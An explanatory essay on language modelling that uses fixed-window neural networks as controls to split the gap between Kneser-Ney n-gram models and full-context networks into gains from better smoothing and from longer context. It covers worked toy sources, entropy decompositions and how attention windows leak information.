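# Fixed-window neural language models as controls: separating better smoothing from longer context

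## Counts, networks and two explanations for the gap between them

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text, given the words before it. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which a reasonable model gives much of the probability to words like "blue" or "clear" and almost none to "refrigerator". Speech recognisers and translation systems have long relied on such predictions, and large language models gain much of their ability from training on the same task.

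For nearly three decades, the best language models worked by counting short word sequences (Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues, 2024, *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks*). Neural networks then outperformed them by a wide margin. The cause is hard to identify because the networks usually differed from the counting models in two ways at once: they used a different method to turn the same evidence into probabilities, and they could draw on much more of the preceding text.

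Language models predict tokens. In older work a token is usually a whole word, while current systems mostly use pieces of words so that a fixed vocabulary can spell any word. A window of four tokens therefore covers less text in a current system than in an older one.

### Loss and perplexity

Researchers score a language model on text it was not trained on, recording the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats. Lower is better for both. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens has a perplexity of 100.

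Jurafsky and Martin give a small example with a language of three words, red, green and blue, and the test text "red red red red blue". Model A gives each colour a probability of 1/3 at every position. Its loss is ln 3, about 1.10 nats, and its perplexity is 3. Model B gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each. Its loss is 2.30 nats on the one blue but only 0.22 on each red, so its average loss is 0.64 nats and its perplexity is 1.89.

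Losses are better than perplexities for dividing an improvement into parts, because the same saving in loss can correspond to very different drops in perplexity. A fall in perplexity from 200 to 100 saves 0.69 nats, and so does a fall from 20 to 10. Papers still mostly report perplexities. Goodman, in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, suspects this is because a 20% cut in perplexity sounds much better than a saving of 0.32 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats). Both measures are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary.

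### Models made of counts

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. An n-gram model estimates the probability of the next word from counts of such sequences and ignores everything further back:

P(next word | all preceding words) ≈ P(next word | last n − 1 words)

This is called a Markov assumption, after the mathematician Andrey Markov, who in 1913 used the previous one or two letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* to predict whether the next letter was a vowel or a consonant.

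The n in "n-gram" includes the word being predicted, so an n-gram model has a window of k = n − 1 preceding words. A bigram model uses one preceding word, a trigram model two and a 5-gram model four. A neural network described as a "5-gram" network also uses four.

Even a very short window improves prediction a lot. Jurafsky and Martin report models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, with test perplexities of 962 for no context, 170 for one preceding word and 109 for two. The first word of context reduces the loss by 1.73 nats and the second by another 0.44.

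The obvious way to estimate the probability of a word w after a context h is to divide the number of times w follows h by the number of times h occurs. In Goodman's example, the training text contains "party on" 20 times but never "party on Tuesday", so the estimate for "Tuesday" after "party on" is zero. If a single word in the test text gets a probability of zero, the probability of the whole text is zero and the loss is infinite. Estimates can also be far too high. If "party on Stan Chen's birthday" occurs once, "Stan" gets a probability of 1/20 after "party on". Smoothing methods correct both errors by moving some probability from sequences in the training text to sequences that are missing from it.

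Back-off methods use the count of the full sequence, somewhat reduced, if it occurs in the training text. Otherwise, they drop the most distant word of the context and try again, down to single words if necessary. Interpolation always mixes the long-context and short-context estimates, even when the full sequence has a count. Goodman finds that interpolation typically works better, because a count of one or two gives a poor estimate and back-off relies on it without using the shorter contexts.

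Kneser-Ney smoothing, in its interpolated form, adds two ideas. The first is to subtract a fixed discount d from every count. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Kneser-Ney Smoothing*, trace this to a check on newswire text: word pairs that occurred 4 times in one 22-million-word sample occurred on average 3.23 times in another sample of the same size, and a discount of about 0.75 fits most of the other low counts as well. The second idea concerns the short-context estimate. "Francisco" may be a common word, but it follows almost nothing except "San", so its overall frequency is a bad guide to whether it will turn up after some other word. Kneser-Ney therefore asks how many different words have preceded it. For a bigram model, with v as the preceding word:

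P(w | v) = max(count(v w) − d, 0) / count(v) + λ(v) × Pcont(w)

Here Pcont(w) is the number of different words that precede w in the training text, divided by the number of different word pairs in that text. The weight λ(v) is the probability freed by the discounts, so the probabilities still sum to one.

In an invented corpus with 1,000 different word pairs, "on" occurs 20 times. It is followed by "Monday" 10 times, "Friday" 6, "top" 3 and "Stan" once. Discounting each of these four counts by 0.75 frees 3 counts out of 20, so λ is 0.15. "Tuesday" and "Francisco" each occur 40 times, but never after "on".

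| Word | Count after "on" | Different words that precede it | Raw estimate | Interpolated Kneser-Ney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.467 |
| Stan | 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.0128 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0.0045 |
| Francisco | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00015 |

The estimate for "Stan" drops to about a quarter of its raw value, and "Tuesday" becomes thirty times as likely as "Francisco" although the two words are equally common. For longer windows, the formula is recursive. A 5-gram estimate mixes in a 4-gram estimate, which mixes in a trigram estimate, and so on. A refinement with separate discounts for counts of one, two, and three or more became the standard baseline for n-gram models, and it is a strong one to compare networks against.

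### Why counts gain little from a longer window

A counting model does much better with two preceding words than with one, but extending the context to ten mostly fails because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, with a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows about 844 million word pairs and 7 × 10^17 four-word sequences, so nearly all possible sequences have a count of zero, including a great many perfectly good ones. More text helps, but not enough to offset the exponential growth.

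When a 5-gram model has not seen a four-word context in training, it has to rely on the last three words, or two, or one. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) pointed out in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* that the 5-gram models of their day made most of their predictions from a much shorter context than four words. Goodman tried n-grams up to length 20 and found that the gains had levelled off by length 5 to 7.

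Such a plateau shows that counts can't extract much information about the next word from the words further back, given that amount of text. Another estimator might, so the plateau doesn't mean that those words carry little information.

### How a network shares evidence

Bengio and colleagues proposed such an estimator. Their network stores a list of 30 to 100 numbers, now usually called an embedding, for each word in a vocabulary of around 17,000 words. To predict the next word, the network looks up the embeddings of the last n − 1 words, joins them into one vector, passes this through a hidden layer, and converts the output into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the embeddings and the rest of the network together to raise the probability of the words that actually come next.

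Suppose the training text contains "the cat ran" but never "the dog ran". A trigram table treats "the cat" and "the dog" as separate, unrelated entries, so this phrase adds one only to the count of "ran" after "the cat". Kneser-Ney smoothing does pass on a little of this evidence through the shorter contexts, because "ran" has now appeared after one more word, but it passes on the same evidence to "the refrigerator" as to "the dog".

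In the network, "cat" and "dog" get similar embeddings because they appear in similar contexts. The function from embeddings to probabilities is smooth, so similar inputs give similar outputs. A training step that makes "ran" more likely after "the cat" also makes it more likely after "the dog", but has much less effect after "the refrigerator". One training sentence therefore affects the estimates for many similar sentences that never occurred. The network's size also grows only in proportion to the window, while a full table of counts grows exponentially.

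Counting models can imitate some of this by sorting words into classes. "Party on Wednesday" and "party on Friday" then become evidence for any weekday after "party on", including "Tuesday". According to Jurafsky and Martin, though, class-based models added only a little to well-smoothed n-grams.

The network needs no extra context in the cat-and-dog example, where both models predict from the same two words.

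### Two explanations

So there are two candidate explanations for why neural networks predict text better than n-gram models.

- **Better smoothing.** Given the same few preceding words, the network produces better probabilities, above all for sequences that are rare or absent in the training text.
- **Longer context.** The network has access to words that the n-gram model never receives, and some of those words help.

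Neural models may outperform n-gram models because they smooth better, because they use longer context, or both, and the literature has long recognized both explanations. Bengio and colleagues criticized n-gram models for ignoring words more than one or two back and the similarity between words. *NN-grams* (2016), a paper on speech recognition, credits neural models with better smoothing for rare words and with a memory for distant ones. In *Measuring the Influence of Long Range Dependencies with Neural Network Language Models*, Le, Allauzen and Yvon (2012) thought that people often overlooked the ability to handle longer contexts. Now that language models routinely take in thousands of words, people are probably more likely to overlook the better smoothing.

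The two explanations also interact, because good smoothing helps a model use more distant words. On one small corpus, Bengio and colleagues found that their network improved when its window grew from two words to four, while the n-gram models did not.

The usual comparison, between an n-gram model and a recurrent network, doesn't show how much of the gap comes from better smoothing and how much from longer context. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, a standard test built from about 0.8 billion words of text, Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, got a perplexity of 67.6 from a 5-gram model with Kneser-Ney smoothing. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, reached 30.0 with a single LSTM, which is 0.81 nats per word lower. An LSTM (long short-term memory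 network) is a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of the text so far, with no fixed limit on how far back that summary can reach.

The LSTM's longer reach could account for all, some or none of the gap between these two numbers, depending on how an equally good network restricted to the last four words would score. A score of 30.0 would mean the longer reach contributed nothing, and a score of 67.6 would mean it contributed everything. One popular explanation is that the LSTM uses the topic of the previous paragraph, but it can't do so here because the benchmark's sentences are in random order. How much it gained from words five or more back within the same sentence is still unknown.

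Unequal training can make the gap even harder to explain. Le and colleagues pointed out that the recurrent networks of 2012 could not handle large training corpora as easily as n-gram models, which made it hard to compare the two fairly and to judge the value of very long contexts.

### A third model

Training a neural network with the same window as the n-gram model can separate the two explanations. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio, 2017) does this with an LSTM that processes only the last n − 1 words for each prediction and then discards its internal state. A fixed-window network is any neural language model whose predictions can depend only on the last k tokens. It shares its window with the n-gram model and its method of estimation with the full-context network, so each comparison can change one thing at a time. Any advantage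 it has over the n-gram model can't come from longer context. If the full-context network does better still, and the two networks are otherwise alike, better smoothing of the short window can't explain the further gain. The losses of the three models therefore divide the gap between the n-gram model and the full-context network into these two parts.

This matters for anyone trying to work out what a network is doing internally. If a 5-gram model gives a word a probability of 0.001 and a large network gives it 0.4, the gap shows only that local counts don't explain the network's prediction. It doesn't show that the network is using something further back, because local statistics that the counts fail to capture could also explain the prediction.

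Suppose the last four words are "spaniel by the gate" and the next word is "barked". The training text never contains "spaniel by the gate", so the 5-gram model falls back on "by the gate" and drops "spaniel", the word that matters for the prediction. A fixed-window network given the same four words can treat "spaniel" much like "dog" and predict "barked" well. A researcher who doesn't check what probability this network gives "barked" may look for a mechanism that carries information across paragraphs, when the thing to explain is the similarity between the embeddings of "spaniel" and "dog".

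*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) compared count-based, fixed-window and recurrent models on characters instead of words. With short windows, the count-based model and the fixed-window network performed almost identically, so better smoothing seems to have helped very little there. The best recurrent network still beat a 20-gram model, and on Linux kernel source code its largest advantages included brackets and whitespace, which give a C program its structure. A closing bracket depends on an opening one that may be far away, so longer context is a plausible explanation for the advantage on those characters.

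The argument would be stronger if the control had kept working as the window grew. Instead, the fixed-window network began to overfit, fitting peculiarities of its training text that did not carry over to new text, and it did worse than the count-based models. At those lengths, its loss reflects the limits of that particular network more than the limits of a window that size.

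## How a fixed-window network splits the gap

Let C_k be the n-gram model (C for counts), N_k the fixed-window network and F the full-context network. C_k and N_k both predict from the last k tokens, while F can use all the preceding text available to it. If L(M) is the loss of a model M on the test text, then

L(C_k) − L(F) = [L(C_k) − L(N_k)] + [L(N_k) − L(F)]

The gap to explain, L(C_k) − L(F), is the sum of the smoothing gain, L(C_k) − L(N_k), and the context gain, L(N_k) − L(F).

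The equation would hold with any number in place of L(N_k), because that number cancels. So the arithmetic alone doesn't show that the two gains measure smoothing and context, and whether they do depends on what each loss consists of.

In one case, the link between smoothing in a neural network and the smoothing of counts is exact. Label smoothing is a training penalty that pulls a network's predictions towards equal probabilities for all words. Malagutti and colleagues proved that applying this penalty to an n-gram model has the same effect as adding a small constant to every count, which is one of the simplest smoothing methods.

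### Entropy plus estimation error

Suppose someone knew the true probability p(x | c) of each token x after each context c of k tokens. Predicting with those probabilities would give the lowest loss that a window of k tokens allows. This is the conditional entropy H_k:

H_k = average over contexts c of −Σ p(x | c) log p(x | c)

The sum runs over all tokens x, and each context counts in proportion to how often it occurs. H_k is above zero for ordinary text because the last k tokens rarely determine the next token.

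A real model gives probabilities q(x | c) that differ from the true ones, and the difference costs it something. In a single context its expected loss is −Σ p log q. Adding and subtracting Σ p log p splits this into two parts:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p / q)

The last sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, written D(p ‖ q). It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. If a coin is fair and a model gives heads a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.74 bits per toss. If the model gives zero probability to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite.

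Averaging over contexts gives the loss of any model with a window of k tokens:

L(M) = H_k + e(M)

Here e(M) is the model's estimation error, the average divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write the loss of a transformer, the type of network behind current large language models, this way at each context length. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, use the same split but call the two parts "Bayes risk" and "approximation loss".

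H_k depends on the text and on k, but not on the model. It never rises as k grows, since a predictor that sees more tokens can always ignore the extra ones. Only the estimation error, e(M), depends on the model. It is higher when there is too little training text, but also when the network is too small, when training stops too early, or when the training text comes from a different kind of source than the test text.

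These are statements about expected losses, but a test text is a finite sample. Some passages are harder to predict than others, so all the models need to predict the same tokens. Otherwise a difference between passages could be mistaken for a difference between models.

### Why the smoothing gain is clean

C_k and N_k have the same window, so the same H_k appears in both losses:

L(C_k) − L(N_k)
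= [H_k + e(C_k)] − [H_k + e(N_k)]
= e(C_k) − e(N_k)

H_k cancels, so the difference contains only estimation error. Text beyond the window can't affect it, however much that text might reveal about the next token. The calculation also doesn't require knowing H_k, which nobody can compute directly for real text.

The smoothing gain is clean only in this sense, and it still describes one particular n-gram model and network. Since e(N_k) can't be negative, the gain can never exceed e(C_k), which is all the room for improvement at that window. A flawed network achieves less than that. A positive smoothing gain is therefore solid evidence that better estimation helps at window k, but a gain of zero could mean either that the counts were already near the limit or that the network was badly trained.

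### What gets into the context gain

F has more text to work with, so its loss has a different floor. Let H_F be the conditional entropy of the next token given all the text available to F. Then

L(N_k) − L(F)
= [H_k + e(N_k)] − [H_F + e(F)]
= [H_k − H_F] + [e(N_k) − e(F)]

The difference H_k − H_F is the conditional mutual information between the next token and the text before the window, given the last k tokens. It is how much an ideal predictor's uncertainty about the next token drops, on average, when it sees the earlier text as well as the window. It is never negative, and it is zero if the earlier text adds no information about the next token.

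*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) uses nearly the same decomposition in a proof. It compares a predictor limited to a short window with an ideal one that has the whole history, and shows that the shortfall is exactly this conditional mutual information plus the short-window predictor's estimation error. It then shows that the mutual information can't stay large as the window grows. If the whole past and the whole future of a sequence share I nats of information, the best predictor with a window of k falls short of the ideal by at most I / k nats per token on average. This is because a surprising token must carry information about the distant past, and that token is then inside the window for the predictions that follow.

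For example, suppose a hidden state with 1,000 possible values drives a sequence. Then I is at most ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, and a window of 20 tokens is within 0.35 nats of the ideal. The bound is uninformative if I is infinite, which may be the case for real text. It also applies only to average error. As Sharan and colleagues point out, guessing common words like "a" and "the" correctly lowers average error a lot, so a small context gain can still include a large benefit on a few important tokens.

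The context gain, e(N_k) − e(F), depends on how well N_k is trained. Poor training raises e(N_k), which increases the context gain and reduces the smoothing gain by the same amount, even though the text beyond the window is no more informative. If the control's loss is 0.1 nats higher than it should be, the reported smoothing gain will be 0.1 nats too small and the context gain 0.1 nats too large. The total will still be correct, and the error cannot be detected from the three losses alone.

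So a weak control always favours the longer-context explanation. The overfitted network in the 2015 comparison on characters is an example.

There is no strong reason to expect the two estimation errors to be about equal, even if both networks are competently trained, because a longer context gives a network more to learn. Shi and colleagues trained a six-layer version of GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, with different context lengths on between 200 million and 750 million tokens of web text. For each amount of training text, the loss on new text fell until the context reached a best length, then rose. This best length grew with the amount of training text. Past it, the extra context raises estimation error by more than its information lowers the loss, so the measured context gain from those tokens is negative.

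The same thing happened in machine translation. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues measured how much a translation system's loss falls when it receives the preceding sentences as well as the current one (*Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, 2021). In a system trained only on about 200,000 sentence pairs, most of the benefit came from the first extra sentence, and adding more sentences in the source language sometimes reduced the benefit. Adding context can't lower the true mutual information, so the decline has to come from estimation error.

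Fernandes and colleagues also warn that if separate models are used with and without context, their architecture, training procedure and random seed can contribute to the difference. They avoided this by training a single model that could work with or without the extra sentences. That removes some sources of difference, but it doesn't guarantee equal estimation errors with and without context, as their declining curve illustrates.

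The context gain is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information beyond the window. Each measured loss is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, and subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't bound the difference in either direction. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, make this point about their own method, which estimates mutual information as a difference of two such losses. They still recommend it for two reasons. Methods that guarantee a lower bound without assumptions about the data can't guarantee a bound larger than roughly the logarithm of the number of samples, and in their synthetic experiments the difference of losses gave better estimates than existing methods that maximise a lower bound. It seems right to treat the context gain the same way, as a reasonable estimate if both networks are good.

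Another response is to change what the context gain should measure. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) imagine a text that gives a hash (a scrambled version) of a user's password and later reaches the words "The user's password is". In principle, the hash narrows the password down to a few candidates, because a predictor could hash every possible password and see which ones match. No practical predictor can do this. The context gain is therefore zero even though the conditional mutual information is high, because F's estimation error is as large as the information it fails to extract.

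They therefore use "usable information", which is how much the extra context reduces the lowest loss a given type of model can reach. This is probably the more relevant quantity for explaining why networks predict better than counts, since information that no network can extract doesn't explain any network's success. But the definition compares the best models of each kind, so an estimate can still be wrong if N_k is badly trained.

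### A source where only context helps

The gains are easiest to check on artificial sources for which every H_k has an exact value. One such source is a sequence of zeros and ones in which each symbol copies the one three places back with probability 0.9 and otherwise is its opposite. A typical stretch is 011 011 010 010, where the ninth symbol is a failed copy.

The sequence is really three separate sequences woven together, since positions 1, 4, 7 and so on depend only on each other. The last one or two symbols belong to the other two sequences and reveal nothing about the next symbol. With a window of 0, 1 or 2, the next symbol is a fair coin toss:

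H_0 = H_1 = H_2 = 1 bit

With a window of three, the predictor has the symbol that matters:

H_3 = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

Longer windows don't lower this any further, because the remaining uncertainty is whether the copy succeeds, and earlier symbols have no bearing on that.

No smoothing method can help below k = 3. A counting model with a window of two has only four contexts to learn, so with a reasonable amount of training text its loss is almost exactly 1 bit, and no network with the same window can do better. The smoothing gain is therefore zero, and the context gain is 0.531 bits. At k = 3 both gains are zero because a counting model easily learns the eight contexts, so a researcher comparing a 4-gram model with a large network would find no gap.

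The sequence looks completely random to the two-symbol predictor. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) studies the general effect, in which any structure an observer misses raises the observer's estimate of how random the source is.

A bad control would distort both gains on this source. Suppose N_2 has overfitted and gives a probability of 0.7 to whichever symbol followed each context slightly more often in training. The true probabilities are still one half each, so its loss is 1.126 bits. The measured context gain rises from 0.531 to 0.657 bits, and the smoothing gain falls to −0.126 bits. Here the negative smoothing gain is a sign that something is wrong. If the counts had been poor as well, the smoothing gain could have stayed positive, and the fault would have gone unnoticed.

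### A source where only smoothing helps

*Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning* (2022) uses a vocabulary of 12 words divided into three classes of four. One class is dairy (butter, cheese, cream, yogurt) and another is vegetables (potato, carrot, leek, lettuce). The words within a class are interchangeable.

Suppose a simple next-word source uses the same vocabulary and always cycles from a dairy word to a vegetable to a word of the third class, then back to a dairy word, with the four words in each class equally likely. Without any context, all 12 words are equally likely, so H_0 is log₂ 12, or 3.585 bits. The previous word determines the next class and leaves four equally likely words, so H_1 is 2 bits, and words further back don't reduce it.

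Suppose a 37-word training text contains 36 of the 48 possible word pairs, once each. Every word is followed by three of its four possible successors and preceded by three of its four possible predecessors. After "butter", for example, the text has "potato", "carrot" and "leek" once each, but never "lettuce".

Interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing with a discount of 0.75 gives each of the three vegetables that followed "butter" a probability of 0.146. It gives 0.0625 to "lettuce" and to each of the eight words from the wrong classes, because they are all equally widespread in the text. Half of the probability therefore goes to words that can't follow "butter". The loss is 3.08 bits, and even the best discount for this source, 1/3, still leaves a loss of 2.79 bits.

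A model that knows the classes gives each vegetable a probability of 0.25 and reaches the limit of 2 bits. The text contains enough evidence to work out the classes, since any two dairy words share two successors and a dairy word shares none with a word from another class. So with the usual discount, the smoothing gain at a window of one word is 1.08 bits and the context gain is zero.

| Source and window | Counts | Fixed-window network | Full-context network | Smoothing gain | Context gain |
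|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, k = 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Copying, k = 2, overfitted control | 1.000 | 1.126 | 0.469 | −0.126 | 0.657 |
| Word classes, k = 1 | 3.083 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.083 | 0 |

All the figures are in bits, and apart from the overfitted control they assume that the networks have learned their source perfectly.

A counting model with the right classes would achieve the same smoothing gain. Goodman measured something close to this on business news, using models that all saw the same two preceding words. His best class-based models improved on the plain trigram model by about 0.2 bits with little training text and by about 0.1 bits with the largest amount. The smaller gain makes sense because more text makes the counts more reliable, which leaves less need to borrow evidence from similar words. In the toy source, a text long enough to contain every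 pair many times would bring the counting model close to 2 bits and the smoothing gain close to zero.

### Changing the estimator or the window first

Two estimation methods, counting and neural networks, and two context windows, short and long, make four possible models. The usual comparison covers only two of them, a counting model with the short window and a neural network with the long one. The fixed-window network is the third, a neural network with the short window. The fourth is a counting model with the long window.

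The word-class source fills in all four, with a short window of no words and a long one of one word. Losses are in bits:

| | No preceding words | One preceding word |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | 3.585 | 3.083 |
| Network | 3.585 | 2.000 |

The total gap, from the top left to the bottom right, is 1.585 bits. If we change the estimator first (down, then across), the smoothing gain is zero, because the network is no better than counts when neither has any context, and all 1.585 bits are attributed to longer context. If we change the window first (across, then down), only 0.502 bits are attributed to longer context and the other 1.083, about two thirds of the total, to better smoothing.

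Both calculations are correct, and they disagree because each improvement makes the other more valuable. The previous word is worth 1.585 bits to the network but only 0.502 bits to the counts. The difference, 1.083 bits, is the interaction:

interaction = [L(N_short) − L(N_long)] − [L(C_short) − L(C_long)]

The interaction is also how much the network's advantage over count-based models grows when the window gets longer. The order of the two changes doesn't matter if the interaction is zero, but a positive interaction is counted as part of the effect of whichever change comes second.

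For the same reason, the two contributions need not sum to the total gain when each is measured from the same starting point. Here, switching only the estimator gains nothing and switching only the window gains 0.502 bits, but switching both gains 1.585 bits.

Substituting entropy plus estimation error for each loss is informative here too. H_short and H_long both cancel, which leaves

interaction = [e(C_long) − e(C_short)] − [e(N_long) − e(N_short)]

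The interaction measures how much more estimation error grows for the count model than for the network as the window lengthens. It does not depend on how much information the extra words carry. For text it should usually be positive, because a count model estimates the probabilities for each context almost separately.

Interactions of this kind appear even among counting models. Goodman compared Kneser-Ney smoothing with Katz smoothing, an older back-off method, at many n-gram lengths. The Katz models were best at around three words and got worse beyond that, while the Kneser-Ney models kept improving until they levelled off. He attributed the difference to the larger number of sequences with a count of one among longer n-grams, which back-off handles badly. So with the same training text, five-word sequences predict better than three-word ones under Kneser-Ney smoothing but worse under Katz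 smoothing.

Which order is better depends on the question. Changing the window first measures the value of the extra words using counts, the estimator least able to use them. A small context gain is therefore almost certain and is little evidence about the text. Changing the estimator first, as in the identity at the start, measures how much the extra words help a model that can use them. This order is better for finding out how much of a network's advantage depends on text that the n-gram model never receives. But it assigns the whole interaction to context, which matters when quoting the resulting percentages.

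The split also depends on k, so a control at a single window measures it only for that window. With k = 0 as the short window, the gap on the word-class source appears to come entirely from longer context, while with k = 1 it comes entirely from better smoothing.

Another option is to average over both orders, which gives what economists call the Shapley value. Each change is then credited with its effect alone plus half of the interaction. For the word-class source, this gives 0.54 bits for smoothing and 1.04 bits for context. The average is a fair way to get a single pair of numbers because the two shares always add up to the total and neither depends on which change comes second.

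The average doesn't settle which explanation is right. Here it assigns 0.54 bits to smoothing, although better smoothing gives no improvement without the longer window. Splitting the interaction 50:50 is a convention, and two sources with very different tables can have the same averages. The four losses contain more information than any split of them, and the fourth model is often easy to add because a counting model with a longer window needs no neural network training.

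## Building a fixed-window network that is a valid control

A fixed-window network is a valid control if its predictions depend only on the last k tokens and its loss is close to H_k, the lowest loss that a window of k tokens allows. Researchers can check the first condition exactly, because it depends on the network's wiring. They can't directly check how close the loss is to H_k, so they rely on careful training and on comparisons that would expose a bad control.

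### Enforcing the window

The input of a feedforward network is the concatenated embeddings of the last k tokens, so earlier text cannot affect its predictions unless someone adds another input. Sun and Iyyer (2021), in *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, did this in a modernised, 16-layer version of the network. They added weighted averages of the embeddings from before the window, and perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million words, fell from 41.9 to 31.7. That is a reduction in loss of 0.28 nats from a rough summary of the distant text. They removed the averages when they compared short windows.

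An LSTM normally carries its state from word to word. Chelba and colleagues instead reset the state to zero before each prediction and fed in the last k words again. Training took roughly ten times as long as for an ordinary LSTM, which processes each word once.

As a shortcut, researchers usually cut the training text into segments and compute gradients within one segment at a time. This doesn't limit the network's window, because its state carries over from each segment to the next. When Chelba and colleagues shortened the segments from 35 words to 4 on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of about a million words of news text, perplexity rose only from 84 to 88. An LSTM restricted to four words of context had a perplexity of 104. Training on short segments therefore doesn't show that an LSTM doesn't use distant words.

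In a convolutional network, each layer combines a few neighbouring positions of the layer below, and the number of positions is its kernel width. Each layer extends the window by its kernel width minus one:

k = 1 + sum over layers of (kernel width − 1)

In *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2017), Dauphin, Fan and colleagues used one network with eight layers of width 4, so its window is 1 + 8 × 3 = 25 tokens. They shifted the inputs so that no position could use later words, and filled the missing positions at the start of a text with zeros.

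A transformer uses attention, which lets each position in a layer draw on earlier positions in the layer below, with weights that depend on their content. The simplest way to limit its window is to give it only the last k tokens and keep only the prediction after the last one. This takes a lot of computation because the network must recompute its states for every prediction, whereas a transformer normally computes each token's state once and reuses it for all later predictions. Suppose the window is four tokens. To predict token 13, the network can use only tokens 9 to 12, so it computes the state for token 10 from tokens 9 and 10. To predict token 14, it can use only tokens 10 to 13, so it must recompute the state for token 10 from token 10 alone.

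Recomputing the window for every prediction takes longer as the window grows. In *Shortformer*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2020) ran a transformer with inputs of 32 tokens. It processed about 2,400 tokens a second when it reused its states within each block of 32, and 74 when it recomputed the window for every prediction, which is 32 times slower.

### Why stacked local attention has a longer window

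Many transformers use local attention, also called sliding-window attention, in which each position attends only to the w most recent positions of the layer below, including its own. This gives a window of w tokens in a single-layer model, but a longer one in a model with several layers, because the states in the layer below already contain information from further back.

Take a network with three layers and w = 3, which has to predict "barked" after "Spaniels sleeping by the old gate suddenly":

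- Layer 1 at "by" draws on the words "Spaniels", "sleeping" and "by".
- Layer 2 at "old" draws on layer 1 at "by", "the" and "old".
- Layer 3 at "suddenly" draws on layer 2 at "old", "gate" and "suddenly", and its output gives the prediction.

This leaves a path from the first word to the prediction:

Spaniels → by → old → suddenly → prediction of "barked"

Each layer adds at most w − 1 positions to the path, so a stack of L layers has the window

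k = L(w − 1) + 1

Here that is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 tokens, even though each layer's window is only three tokens. *LT2* (2026) proves the formula by induction for a single layer applied repeatedly. A single application has a window of w by definition. Each further application extends the window by w − 1 tokens, because it draws on states up to w − 1 positions back, and the oldest of these already has the full window of the previous applications.

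*Mistral 7B* (2023) describes an open-weight language model with 32 layers and w = 4,096. The formula gives a window of 32 × 4,095 + 1 = 131,041 tokens, which matches the paper's theoretical span of about 131,000.

The formula also shows when local attention can work as a control. Five layers with w = 4 give a true window of 16. But a 16-layer network can't have a window of four if every layer attends to earlier positions, because even w = 2 gives a window of 17.

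In practice, much less information gets through than the formula allows. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the effective reach stays proportional to w regardless of depth, because information gets diluted and residual connections favour recent tokens. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) describes a reach that grows with depth, but more slowly than the number of layers. In the retrieval test of *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026), Mistral 7B's limit fell between 4,089 and 4,098 tokens, almost exactly at w.

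The leak can still matter for a control with a short window, because the most important tokens outside the window are those just beyond its edge, and information from those can get through very well. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) gave five pretrained models a secret code followed by filler text, then asked for the code. The models kept their stored states for only the latest 512 positions. Once the code's own state was no longer available, Mistral 7B still chose the right code from four candidates in 97% of trials. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B did so in every trial, while the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In a version with a longer introduction to the code, Mistral 7B still scored 89% eight positions further out.

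The code survived because the states of later tokens had encoded it while it was still available. When the models recomputed everything from only the last 512 tokens, and the code had just dropped out of that window, their average accuracy was 24%. So discarding old states doesn't turn a full-context transformer into a fixed-window one.

Discarding old states can also damage the model's predictions. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, kept only the latest 1,024 states of Llama-2-13B, and its perplexity on a book rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens of the text as well brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks worked nearly as well, at 5.60, so the tokens' content hardly mattered. This happens because attention weights must add up to one, and the models learn to put surplus weight on the first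 positions. Discarding old states can therefore make the loss too low, through leaks, or far too high. Recomputing the window for each prediction avoids both problems.

### Three losses at window k

Papers report at least three different numbers as the loss at a window of k tokens.

- The **trained-window loss** comes from a network that had k tokens in training and has k tokens in the test.
- The **truncation loss** comes from a full-context network that gets only the last k tokens in the test.
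- The **position loss** comes from a full-context network reading an ordinary passage, at the point where only k tokens have gone by.

All three predictions depend on only k tokens, so none of these losses can be expected to fall below H_k on the same test tokens. The trained-window loss is the right one for L(N_k). With good training it should be the lowest of the three, so using either of the others is like using a badly trained control.

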